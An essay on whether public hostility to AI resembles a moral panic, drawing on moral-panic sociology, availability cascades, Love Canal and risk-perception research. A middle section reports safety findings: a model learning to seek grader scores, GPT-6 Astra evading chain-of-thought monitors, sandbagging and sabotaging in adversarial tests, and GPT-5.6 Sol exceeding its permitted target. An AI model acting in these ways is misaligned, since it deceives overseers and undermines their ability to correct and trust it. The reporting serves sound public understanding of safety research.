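# Would a mass public backlash against AI track real risks or imagined ones?

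## What a moral panic is, and what alignment researchers fear

Public hostility to artificial intelligence grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Most of the evidence on opinion comes from polls in the United States, in which majorities now call AI bad for society. Over the same period, a much smaller group, AI alignment researchers, has worried about a particular set of failures in the systems themselves. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Misalignment means that the system pursues goals or uses means that they did not intend.

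The public and researchers can both be alarmed about AI but fear different things. If their fears overlap, public anger could give safety proposals political force that researchers can't muster alone. If not, it could lead to rules that don't reduce the worst dangers, or discredit the whole subject of AI risk once the scare has passed. Sociologists have studied moral panics for half a century. A moral panic is a surge of public alarm about a person, group or thing cast as a threat to society, out of proportion to the harm it does. Whether the AI backlash is a moral panic depends partly on how crowds, newspapers and legislatures behave, and partly on what AI systems actually do.

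### Mods, Rockers and folk devils

The sociologist Stanley Cohen based his idea of a moral panic on disturbances in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England, over the Easter bank holiday of 1964. *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) describes a cold, wet holiday when the shops had few customers and the young visitors had little to do. Groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones. Some of them broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police arrested 97 people and charged 24. The local authority put the damage at £513.

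On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading place. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen checked the coverage of this and later seaside incidents against court records, local reporting and his own observations, and found exaggeration nearly everywhere. About a tenth of the Clacton offenders faced charges involving violence, and one charge was for fraudulently obtaining sevenpence of credit for an ice cream. The papers described affluent hordes, and reported that a boy in Margate had offered to pay a £75 fine by cheque. Three days later the boy admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque, but Cohen heard the story again at a magistrates' conference in 1968.

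Besides exaggerating, reporters assumed the trouble would return, and asked teenagers on television about their plans for the next holiday. Cohen thought these predictions helped cause the trouble they foretold. The words "Mod" and "Rocker", which had referred to tastes in clothes and transport, came to mean delinquents, and nobody wanted "another Clacton". The main rivalry at Clacton had been between Londoners and locals. The split the press had described between Mods and Rockers hardened afterwards, partly because of the publicity.

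From this case Cohen drew a general sequence, which *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) breaks into six steps. Some person, group or condition comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it as a stereotype. Editors, bishops and politicians take up positions against it. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Then the threat fades, sinks out of sight or gets worse. The group at the center of the panic, which comes to stand for everything wrong, is called the folk devil. Much of the pressure to act comes from moral entrepreneurs, people or organizations that campaign to have something recognized and treated as a threat. In the case of the Mods and Rockers, Parliament strengthened a drugs law that was already on its way and took up a new one on criminal damage as a direct response.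 Cohen thought these measures served as a ritual as much as a way to fix the problem.

People did break windows in Clacton, and 23 of the 24 people charged had previous convictions. In a later introduction to the book, Cohen explained that the label "moral panic" implies that people have exaggerated the extent or significance of the trouble, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. It does not imply that they imagined the trouble.

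The same introduction discusses a serious wrong that never became a panic. White youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black 18-year-old, in London in 1993, and a judicial inquiry reported in 1999 that institutional racism had damaged the police investigation. The case drew enormous public attention, but Cohen argued that a successful panic needs an enemy with little power, a victim the public can identify with, and a general belief that the wrong runs through the whole society. The police were unsuitable as an enemy because they could deny or bypass the charges, with help from much of the right-wing press. AI companies have money and lobbyists, so in this respect they look more like the police than like teenagers on scooters. The case also shows that the absence of a panic is not evidence that the harm is small.

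Goode and Ben-Yehuda, two sociologists who published their own account in 1994, swapped Cohen's sequence for a checklist. A moral panic on their definition has five features:

- Concern: worry about some group's behavior rises, and shows up in polls, press coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: people come to treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a sizable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
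- Disproportionality: there is a gap between the size of the public reaction and the size of the threat it answers.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and can subside just as fast.

Disproportionality distinguishes a moral panic from a justified reaction. A country under invasion would also show concern, hostility and consensus, but nobody would call that a panic. Identifying a panic therefore requires measuring how far the reaction exceeds the threat, which is harder than it sounds.

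Moral panics are volatile, but the institutions they create can outlast them. Critcher's American example is the campaign over missing children, which grew after a boy named Adam Walsh was abducted and murdered in Florida in 1981. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared each year. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984, the second of which created a national center for missing and exploited children. From 1985 journalists attacked the figures and attention declined, but the center remained.

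Goode and Ben-Yehuda also asked who starts moral panics. One theory is that elites start them to divert attention from problems they can't solve. Goode and Ben-Yehuda found it more convincing that panics come from widespread grassroots anxiety combined with agitation by organized groups from the middle ranks of society. A campaign can therefore have professional organizers even if they didn't create the anxiety behind it.

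### How a fear feeds itself

Neither account fully explains why millions of people come to hold the same mistaken belief at the same time. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, propose a mechanism called an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a fear seems more plausible the more often people repeat it in public. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

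1. A striking event supplies a vivid example.
2. People who know little about the risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold. Each of them is behaving sensibly, since other people might well know more.
3. People who have doubts keep them quiet, or profess the common view, to avoid disapproval.
4. The doubts drop out of public discussion, so alarming examples become still easier to recall, and the next person to consider the matter finds the fear more convincing than the last one did.

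Activists, companies and officials who understand the process can start it deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, whose role is much like that of Cohen's moral entrepreneurs.

The main example in the article is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal there, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school and about 200 houses were then built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and the local press began running stories about burned children and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the result and judged that these levels posed no threat.

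In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local resident, noticed the stories and started going door to door. She urged neighbors to tell doctors and officials about every symptom, even a change in how many pimples they had. The health department answered with figures showing no sign of leukemia, but it didn't explain what the figures meant, and they reassured no one. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. The other residents naturally wanted to know why their health mattered less. Within weeks the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

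By then scientists who had re-examined the evidence were signaling that people had exaggerated the danger, but this made little difference. Anyone who publicly questioned the alarm risked being seen as an accomplice to a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a leaked study had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later discredited it. That May a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

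Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone at Love Canal. Later evidence only partly supports that conclusion. New York's health department traced more than 6,000 former residents through state records. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg et al., 2008) found that their overall death rate did not differ from the state's or the county's. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg et al., 2009) counted 304 cases of cancer, about 5% fewer than state rates would predict. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above expectation, but the numbers were so small that chance could explain the excess. But *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) found a statistically significant excess of premature births among babies born there before the evacuation.

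All three studies share weaknesses that could hide real effects. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, points out that nobody could measure what residents had absorbed before 1978, and that most were still fairly young when the follow-up stopped in 1996. The waste probably did some harm, but much less than the television coverage implied.

A cascade can explain the size of the fear at Love Canal, but not whether the fear was justified, because true beliefs spread the same way. Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for Black civil rights among their examples, and they grant that such campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to a neglected problem. Finding a cascade behind public fear of AI would therefore do little to settle whether the risks are real, and one would still have to examine AI itself.

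### Policy windows

The EPA had been drafting an ambitious bill on abandoned waste dumps before Love Canal made the news in 1978, and the publicity got the bill passed into federal law. This is an example of a policy window, a short period in which public attention lets a prepared proposal become law.

Specialists identify a problem and write a proposal, but legislators ignore it because the issue lacks salience. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which can differ from what they say when asked about it. A voter may tell a pollster that toxic dumps are bad and never think about them again. When an event makes the issue more salient, legislators want to act quickly, and a finished draft is the easiest thing to act on. After a while attention moves elsewhere, and proposals that have not passed are shelved.

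Love Canal opened a window for legislation that lasted about two years. By 1980, according to Kuran and Sunstein, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion of spending over five years. The drugs law that Parliament toughened after the seaside fights was also under way before the fights began.

The content of a law can depend more on who had a draft ready than on what the public feared. Public anger about AI could therefore get a law against misalignment passed even if voters don't understand misalignment, provided somebody has drafted one. An accurate public fear may also help pass a law written for another purpose.

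### The failures that worry alignment researchers

Developers train AI models partly by trial and error. A grader, often another program, scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. One worry is that a model learns to get high scores instead of doing the task. A coding assistant, for example, might learn to make the tests pass without fixing the program. As long as getting a high score requires doing what the user wants, a model that has learned to pursue scores behaves the same as one that has learned to do the task.

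*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test whether a model is seeking a high score or trying to do what users or developers want. If a model starts writing code in a certain style after coming to believe that its grader favors that style, it may be seeking a higher score, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. So the researchers trained models on synthetic documents in which the grader favored one thing and the users or developers favored another, and checked which preference the models' behavior shifted toward. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. The later the version, the more its behavior shifted toward the grader's preference.

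A second worry is that models will deceive their overseers. People who supervise current models rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, then its newest frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), could evade monitors that read this reasoning. Most of the evidence came from tests that instructed the model to evade them, so the finding is more about Astra's abilities than its tendencies. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The finding is still bad news because overseers had been relying on models being unable to evade the monitors. The news outlet Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute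 now".

Covert underperformance means doing worse work than one can without saying so. In a test for dangerous abilities, it would lead evaluators to clear a system they should have stopped. In safety research, it would slow the work without anyone knowing why. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes adversarial tests in which the model sometimes avoided detection by strategically underperforming or carrying out particular acts of sabotage. Here too, researchers were deliberately pushing the model to get past its monitors.

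Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Laboratories can test for only small parts of it. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but according to Transformer, Astra's reasoning far more often includes statements that it may be under evaluation, which makes its good behavior in a test harder to interpret.

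The last fear on the list, a gradual loss of human influence, requires no deception or escape. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one decision after another because AI makes them faster or better, until humans keep formal authority but very little practical authority. No single step looks alarming, so this fear is unlikely to start an availability cascade, which needs a vivid event. Covert underperformance is also unlikely to start one, because it succeeds only when nobody notices it. Of all these failures, an AI system breaking out of its confines is the easiest to picture and therefore the most likely to catch the public's attention.

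The list leaves out two kinds of harm, misuse and social harms. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example in cyberattacks. The system does what its user asks. Social harms such as job loss can arise even when everybody behaves well and the technology works as advertised; a perfectly aligned system could still put a great many translators out of work. Limits on access may hinder a criminal, and wage insurance may help a translator, but neither changes what a model learned in training. A backlash over jobs could be entirely justified and still do nothing about misalignment, so whether a risk is real is a separate question from whether alignment researchers fear it.

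### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each historical scare and to the AI backlash. Was the harm real? Was the reaction in proportion to it? How far did the resulting rule reduce the harm (its "remedy fit")? Did the rule last?

The record on Love Canal is mixed. There was probably some harm, but the reaction was out of proportion to it. A 1987 EPA study found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, at a time when tobacco was killing several hundred thousand of them a year. Superfund, the federal cleanup program that followed, certainly lasted, and by 1994 Congress had allocated it $13.6 billion. Whether it fit the problem is harder to judge. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money would have saved far more lives if the government had spent it on diet and exercise. They may be right, but a program can clean up dumps effectively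 even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

Good answers to the early questions do not guarantee good answers to the later ones, partly because of how people respond to frightening risks. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their water, after reading a vivid description of it. The amounts did not change when the risk varied tenfold. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of getting it was 1% or 100%. Voters who think this way will reward a politician for acting against a danger without looking closely at how much of it the action removes.

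After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, many Americans suspected terrorism. Terrorism is a real danger to aviation in general, but none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile in this case. Kuran and Sunstein report that a White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after its creation, and that President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. They put the direct cost to taxpayers at about $400 million a year. The measures also made flying slower and more expensive, which pushes some travelers to drive instead. Driving is far more dangerous, and Kuran and Sunstein thought the measures might well cause deaths.

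An AI rule could fail in a similar way. Suppose the public comes to share alignment researchers' fear that AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, and a legislature responds by ordering companies to keep a readable record of every model's reasoning. The fear would be accurate, but if a model can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, the records would not reveal its deception to inspectors. Conversely, public anger about something else entirely could let a legislature pass a well-drafted law on testing and oversight, which would work just as well as if the public had feared the right thing.

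## How to tell whether a reaction is out of proportion

Disproportionality is the hardest of the five features of a moral panic to establish, because public reactions and threats aren't measured in the same units. The 1994 book that introduced the features also gave four indicators of disproportionality. The first two are that campaigners exaggerate the figures for a harm or invent them. The third is that other conditions that are at least as harmful get less attention. The fourth is that attention rises while the harm does not.

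### The four indicators at work

Around 2000, American officials estimated that 50,000 people a year, or even 100,000, entered the United States as slaves, many of them forced into prostitution. Congress wrote the lower figure into an anti-trafficking law. *Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2nd ed., 2009) compares the estimate with what the government then found. The government spent $28.5 million on the problem in 2006. One group in Dallas alerted hospitals, police stations and shelters for a year and found three victims. The Justice Department said that cases had risen by 600%, but could not give a reporter documented numbers when asked. Goode and Ben-Yehuda conclude that the practice is virtually nonexistent in the United States. That goes too far, because people held by force are hard to find and afraid to come forward, but nobody had good grounds for the estimate of 50,000 either.

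An earlier version of the same scare seems to have had even less basis in fact. In the early 1900s, newspapers and popular novels told Americans that Asian conspirators were kidnapping farm girls for a "white slave" trade. In 1910 Congress passed the Mann Act, which is still in force and made it a crime to take women across state lines for prostitution. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody at the time produced a single case of kidnapping and forced prostitution.

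To illustrate the neglect of greater harms, they borrow a comparison from the sociologist Barry Glassner. In the 1990s, American journalists called "road rage" a plague, and it attracted more public concern than drunk driving. Road rage killed a couple of dozen motorists a year, while accidents involving drivers who had been drinking killed about 16,000.

Laws against "sexual psychopaths" illustrate the last indicator. A dozen states and the District of Columbia passed them between 1937 and 1950, in much the same way each time. A few serious crimes happened in quick succession and got national coverage. Parents held mass meetings, magazines published articles on how safe readers' daughters were, and legislators approved a bill with little debate. The alarm did not follow an increase in sex crimes in any of these places.

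The 2009 edition added a chapter on the theory's critics, which draws on *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* (Goode, 2008). That article is about LSD, a hallucinogenic drug that alarmed Americans in the 1960s. Goode recalls that the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater danger to the country than the Vietnam War. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a study that claimed the drug damaged chromosomes. Other researchers refuted the claim in 1971, but the press paid much less attention to them. Alcohol can also cause delusions, and it harms unborn children, yet it provoked far less outrage.

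Goode lists further clues to a panic: atrocity stories turn out to be false, people treat a rare outcome as typical, politicians propose to suspend constitutional rights, and everybody uses words such as "epidemic" and "scourge". The false stories are good evidence, but the vocabulary is much weaker evidence because people would also use such words about a real threat. When AI researchers warn of human "extinction", we can't tell from that word, however alarming, whether they are right.

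### Proportionate to what?

The best-known attack on the idea of disproportionality concerns British street robbery. In 1972 and 1973, newspapers and judges became alarmed about "mugging". Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978) that the reaction was out of all proportion, partly because official statistics showed no dramatic worsening of crime.

The criminologist P. J. Waddington replied in 1986, in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, that they had confused a rate of change with an amount of change. Suppose robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in one year and to 2,100 in the next. The growth rate has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the number of additional robberies has risen from 500 to 600. Someone who looks only at the growth rate will think the problem is easing.

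Waddington's other objection was that Hall and colleagues had never said what a proportionate reaction to mugging would look like. The same objection applies to every claimed moral panic. Without such a standard, an analyst who calls a reaction excessive may only be saying that the crime bothers him less than it bothers other people.

Cohen addressed this objection in his 2002 introduction to *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. He conceded that statistics can't measure how a crime harms people or what it symbolizes to them. But he thought one can still often judge whether a reaction is out of proportion. If officials know that about 200 people a year make bogus asylum claims, a newspaper that describes the country as flooded with them is exaggerating, whatever one thinks about immigration.

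*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) separates factual questions from moral ones. How many robberies took place, how much damage they did, and even how large a risk is are factual questions that research can help answer. How outraged people ought to be is a moral question, and observers will go on disagreeing about it. Sociologists tend to find panics where they don't share the moral concern, but checking the evidence still has some value as a test because it can overturn their expectations. Garland cites Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade debunking scares and set out to debunk one about child pornography on the internet. After looking at the evidence, Jenkins concluded that the problem was substantial and that people were neglecting it.

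The judgment also depends on when the analyst makes it. Six months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a magazine asked several specialists in moral panics whether the American reaction was one. They said it fit the model in most respects but refused to call it a panic. Garland suspects that they thought the label was accurate but indecent while people were grieving. At the time, no one knew whether more attacks were coming, either. Within a few years, books and articles were describing the reaction as an enormous moral panic.

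Goode accuses the critics of contradicting themselves. They say that nobody can measure concern against threat, but they also say that concern about LSD was a reasonable response to a real danger, which is a judgment of proportion. This argument works against anyone who makes both claims, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging whether concern is proportionate.

Two limited methods remain, though neither can determine how much anger is warranted. The first is to check particular claims about size, such as how much water a data center uses, against records or meter readings. The second is to compare how people treat two harms of the same kind.

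### Harms that have not happened yet

Sociologists developed moral panic theory by studying public alarm about groups such as teenagers, drug users and muggers. In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the theory fits modern technological dangers badly, and *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) gives a full account of his argument. In a classic panic, powerful people define the problem and blame a weak group. Fear of nuclear power or pollution more often starts among ordinary people. Blame moves from one institution to the next and ends up on the routine practices of large organizations. Experts contradict one another, and nobody can settle the dispute. Above all, these risks lie in the future, so there is no record of harm that could show a claim to be exaggerated.

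This contrast is partly wrong. Cavanagh looked at British press fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000 and found both patterns in a single scare. The child abuser in the chatroom was as clear a folk devil as the Mods had been, but *The Observer* also attacked a director of a company that provided internet access, and *The Telegraph* blamed foreign governments with permissive laws. Garland adds that reactions to technological risk tend to begin with concerns about health and end with judgments about the morality of a way of life. Anger at AI also combines worry about what the systems might do with disapproval of the executives who sell them.

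Ungar's point about timing is harder to answer. Cohen replied, correctly, that projections can be scrutinized too. We can check what data a forecast uses and how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. But these checks may still leave a very wide range of possible answers.

The outcome doesn't always show whether a fear was out of proportion either. Goode and Ben-Yehuda count among their overblown fears the Y2K problem, the worry that computers unable to handle the year 2000 would stop working. The failures that followed were minor and scattered, but programmers had spent years repairing the software beforehand. Countries that prepared far less also had little trouble, so a good part of the effort was probably unnecessary, though nobody can tell how much from the lack of serious failures alone.

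### What people get wrong about deadly risks

Garland urged scholars of moral panics to learn from psychologists, who had been comparing perceived risks with measured ones since the 1970s. Deaths are convenient for this comparison because governments count them.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, how many people in the United States died each year from each of 41 causes. They told some participants that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000. People ranked the causes roughly correctly but overestimated rare ones and underestimated common ones. They also made errors specific to particular causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed some 15 times as many. They put homicide about level with stroke,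 which killed 11 times as many. They thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

People overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones, as the availability heuristic would predict. A year later, Combs and Slovic's *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* reported the same bias in two local newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused people's mistakes, since editors and readers may find the same things interesting.

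The public's fears come from more than miscalculation, so better statistics don't cure them. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) explains why. In the studies it summarizes, people rated dozens of hazards on scales such as how new the hazard is, how much control exposed people have over it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Ratings on some of these scales rise and fall together, so factor analysis, a statistical technique, can condense them into two main dimensions.

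Slovic described two dimensions of how people perceive hazards, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, if it could be catastrophic and fatal, and if the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who benefit. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, and bicycles scored high on neither.

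Dread predicted the public's judgments best. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected deaths per year instead. League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power first in risk among 30 activities and technologies, while a group of 15 experts ranked it 20th.

The League members were right about the usual death toll. In the same line of research, people estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than almost anything else on the list. When asked about a particularly disastrous year, nearly 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths. They may have overestimated how bad an accident would be, but their ranking reflected a concern about the worst case, so a correct figure for the average year would not have changed it.

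### The experts' list and the public's list

In 1987 the EPA tried a similar comparison on its own work. About 75 of its managers and specialists spent months on *Unfinished Business*, an assessment of 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately by cancer risk, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and harm to property and other things people value. Then they compared the results with opinion polls.

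The two lists had little in common. The public put hazardous waste sites first, but most of the specialists' rankings rated them a medium or low risk. The specialists were much more concerned about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and about other indoor air pollution, which hardly troubled the public. The EPA's budget and effort matched the public's list better than the specialists', largely because Congress had set the agency's priorities by law.

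There are two reasons not to treat the specialists' list as correct and the difference as an error. Data were poor for many of the 31 problems, so the rankings rested heavily on professional judgment. The specialists also ranked the risk that remained after existing controls. A waste program that worked perfectly would have pushed waste sites down the list, and a careless reader would have concluded that the program was pointless.

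The specialists ranked global warming among the more serious threats to ecosystems and property, but the public in 1987 barely thought about it. Because it had done almost no measurable harm yet, an analyst who compared public concern with damage already done would have found even that slight concern excessive.

### Dividing attention by harm

The comparison of newspapers with death counts suggests a simple measure. Take a hazard's share of public attention and divide it by its share of harm:

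attention-to-harm ratio = (share of attention) ÷ (share of harm)

A ratio of 1 means that the hazard gets attention in proportion to the damage it does. The hazard gets relatively more attention if the ratio is higher and less if it is lower.

*Does the News Reflect What We Die From?* (Hannah Ritchie, Our World in Data, 2019) uses figures that students at the University of California, San Diego, collected on 13 causes of death in the United States. In 2016, heart disease accounted for about 30% of the deaths from these causes and about 2.5% of their coverage in the *New York Times*, a coverage-to-deaths ratio of about 0.08. Terrorism accounted for less than 0.01% of the deaths and about 36% of the coverage, a ratio of more than 3,600. Per death, terrorism got over 40,000 times as much coverage as heart disease.

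The totals cancel when we compare two hazards. Road rage drew more concern than drunk driving but killed about 24 people a year, compared with drunk driving's 16,000. Its ratio of concern to deaths was therefore at least 16,000 ÷ 24, or nearly 670, times as high.

A large ratio of attention to deaths is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that there is a panic. Newspapers report what is new, so they give less space to familiar causes of death such as heart disease. Murder also harms a neighborhood in ways that the death count leaves out. Attention can even be the reason a death count is low. Few airline passengers die in crashes partly because every crash leads to a public investigation.

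The choice of period matters too. Terrorism killed few Americans in 2016, but it killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on one day in 2001. When a few events cause most of a hazard's deaths, a typical year understates the danger, and an analyst can get very different ratios by choosing different years. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the ratio can't be calculated at all, because the number of deaths to divide by is zero in every year.

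### When the probability is in dispute

The usual fix is to measure expected harm instead of recorded harm. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 expected deaths. Human extinction would mean about 8 billion deaths, counting only people now living, but its probability is hard to estimate.

AI experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. Most of the researchers invited didn't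 reply, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

Forecasters with good records gave lower estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. "Superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI specialists was 3%. The gap stayed wide even though participants spent months trading arguments, with prizes for persuading each other.

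The institute then brought 11 worried people and 11 skeptics together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. Neither group changed its estimate much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

All of these answers predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026, and the forecasters' record on AI since then has been poor. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system reached it in July 2025. That is a reason not to prefer the lower extinction figure just because superforecasters produced it, though people who underestimate how fast AI will improve could still be right that it won't kill everybody.

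Three probabilities of AI extinction roughly span the dispute. A large minority of the surveyed researchers would accept 10%, the skeptics in the eight-week exercise were close to 0.1%, and 0.001% represents people who regard the whole scenario as science fiction. The table spreads the expected deaths over the roughly 75 years left in the century. About 62 million people a year die of all other causes. The ratio uses an illustrative assumption that AI extinction gets 1% of the world's attention to causes of death.

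| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year | Attention-to-harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10.7 million | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 107,000 | 6 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 1,070 | 580 |

In the top row, AI is about nine times as deadly as the world's road traffic, which kills some 1.2 million people a year, and the public is badly neglecting it. In the middle row, it is about as deadly as snakebite and gets somewhat more than its share of attention. In the bottom row, the public's reaction looks like a moral panic. The amount of attention is the same in all three rows, so the verdict depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Someone who calls fear of AI extinction a panic is mostly stating an opinion about that probability.

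These probabilities also depend on how people are asked. In a side experiment to the tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of a few percent for extinction caused by AI. Others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "one in so many", gave a median of less than one in ten million. A poll result on what share of the public expects AI to end humanity may therefore reflect the format of the question as much as what people believe.

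The table equates a 0.001% chance of extinction with 1,070 deaths a year, but the same arithmetic applies to any doomsday story that somebody gives a 0.001% chance, and there is no limit to such stories. I think most risk analysts would ask what evidence supports the probability. Experiments in which AI models deceive their overseers do not yield a number, but they are evidence of a kind that most doomsday stories lack. The calculation also leaves out whether any proposed rule would lower the risk, so a large expected loss is a reason to look for a remedy but does not justify adopting a bad one.

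### When dread is reasonable

A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year causes the same number of expected deaths as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. The experts in Slovic's studies would have ranked the two equally, but the public tends to fear the second kind more, and there are good arguments for the public's view.

Societies learn from ordinary accidents. Cars became safer because engineers and legislators could study many crashes and try again. A society can't try again after a catastrophe that destroys it, so it has to take precautions before the evidence is complete. Averages are also less useful for risks of this kind. A country can plan hospitals and insurance around a hazard that kills 1,000 people a year, but if a million die at once, it may lose the hospitals and insurers too.

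It can also be sensible to fear the unfamiliar. Estimates of road deaths come from decades of counting, and next year's figure will be close to this year's, but an estimate for a new technology could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Slovic pointed out that accidents carry information. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families affected, because people understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system may reveal that the designers were wrong about how it works, and people are right to react to what that implies about future accidents.

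Most of the other factors in dread concern fairness. People object more to a risk when others impose it on them and keep the profits. People who know that two hazards kill the same number can still reasonably be angrier about the one whose victims never agreed to it.

Dread is out of proportion when it stops responding to evidence, as it did for the people in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's arsenic experiment who ignored a tenfold difference in risk. Someone who dreads an AI catastrophe because it would be irreversible has a good reason. But that person should become less afraid if tests show that developers can reliably correct and stop their systems, and more afraid if tests show that they can't.

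## Comic books in 1954 and video games after them

The American campaign against comic books responded to a real problem, juvenile crime, by attacking something that probably had little to do with it. *The "Red-Hot Thrill"* (Mitchell, 2013), a chapter in a history of the scare, describes the worry about this crime after the Second World War. Police made 108,000 juvenile arrests in 1946, and J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, partly blamed films, radio, newspapers and comics.

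Comics were an easy target because they were so common. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that monthly circulation grew from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. About a fifth of the output was crime and horror, and some of it was nasty. In one story, a boy lets his murderous stepmother sink into quicksand, then strolls around the farm humming while others search for her.

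### The evidence against comics

The most prominent critic was Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who treated delinquent children in New York. In his 1954 book *Seduction of the Innocent*, he argued that crime comics damaged children's morals and taught them how to steal. He counted nearly every comic on sale as a crime comic.

Many others shared his view. Ash (2025), in *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul*, traces the movement against comic books to Catholic "decency" campaigns of the 1930s and argues that its main motive was a fear of pictures among people who had grown up with the printed word.

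Wertham's case rested on his patients, almost all of whom read comics. But market surveys found that more than 90% of American children read comics, so about the same share of delinquents would have read them even if comics had no effect on behavior. To show an effect, Wertham needed to compare delinquents with similar children who had stayed out of trouble. He said he had done so but never published the details.

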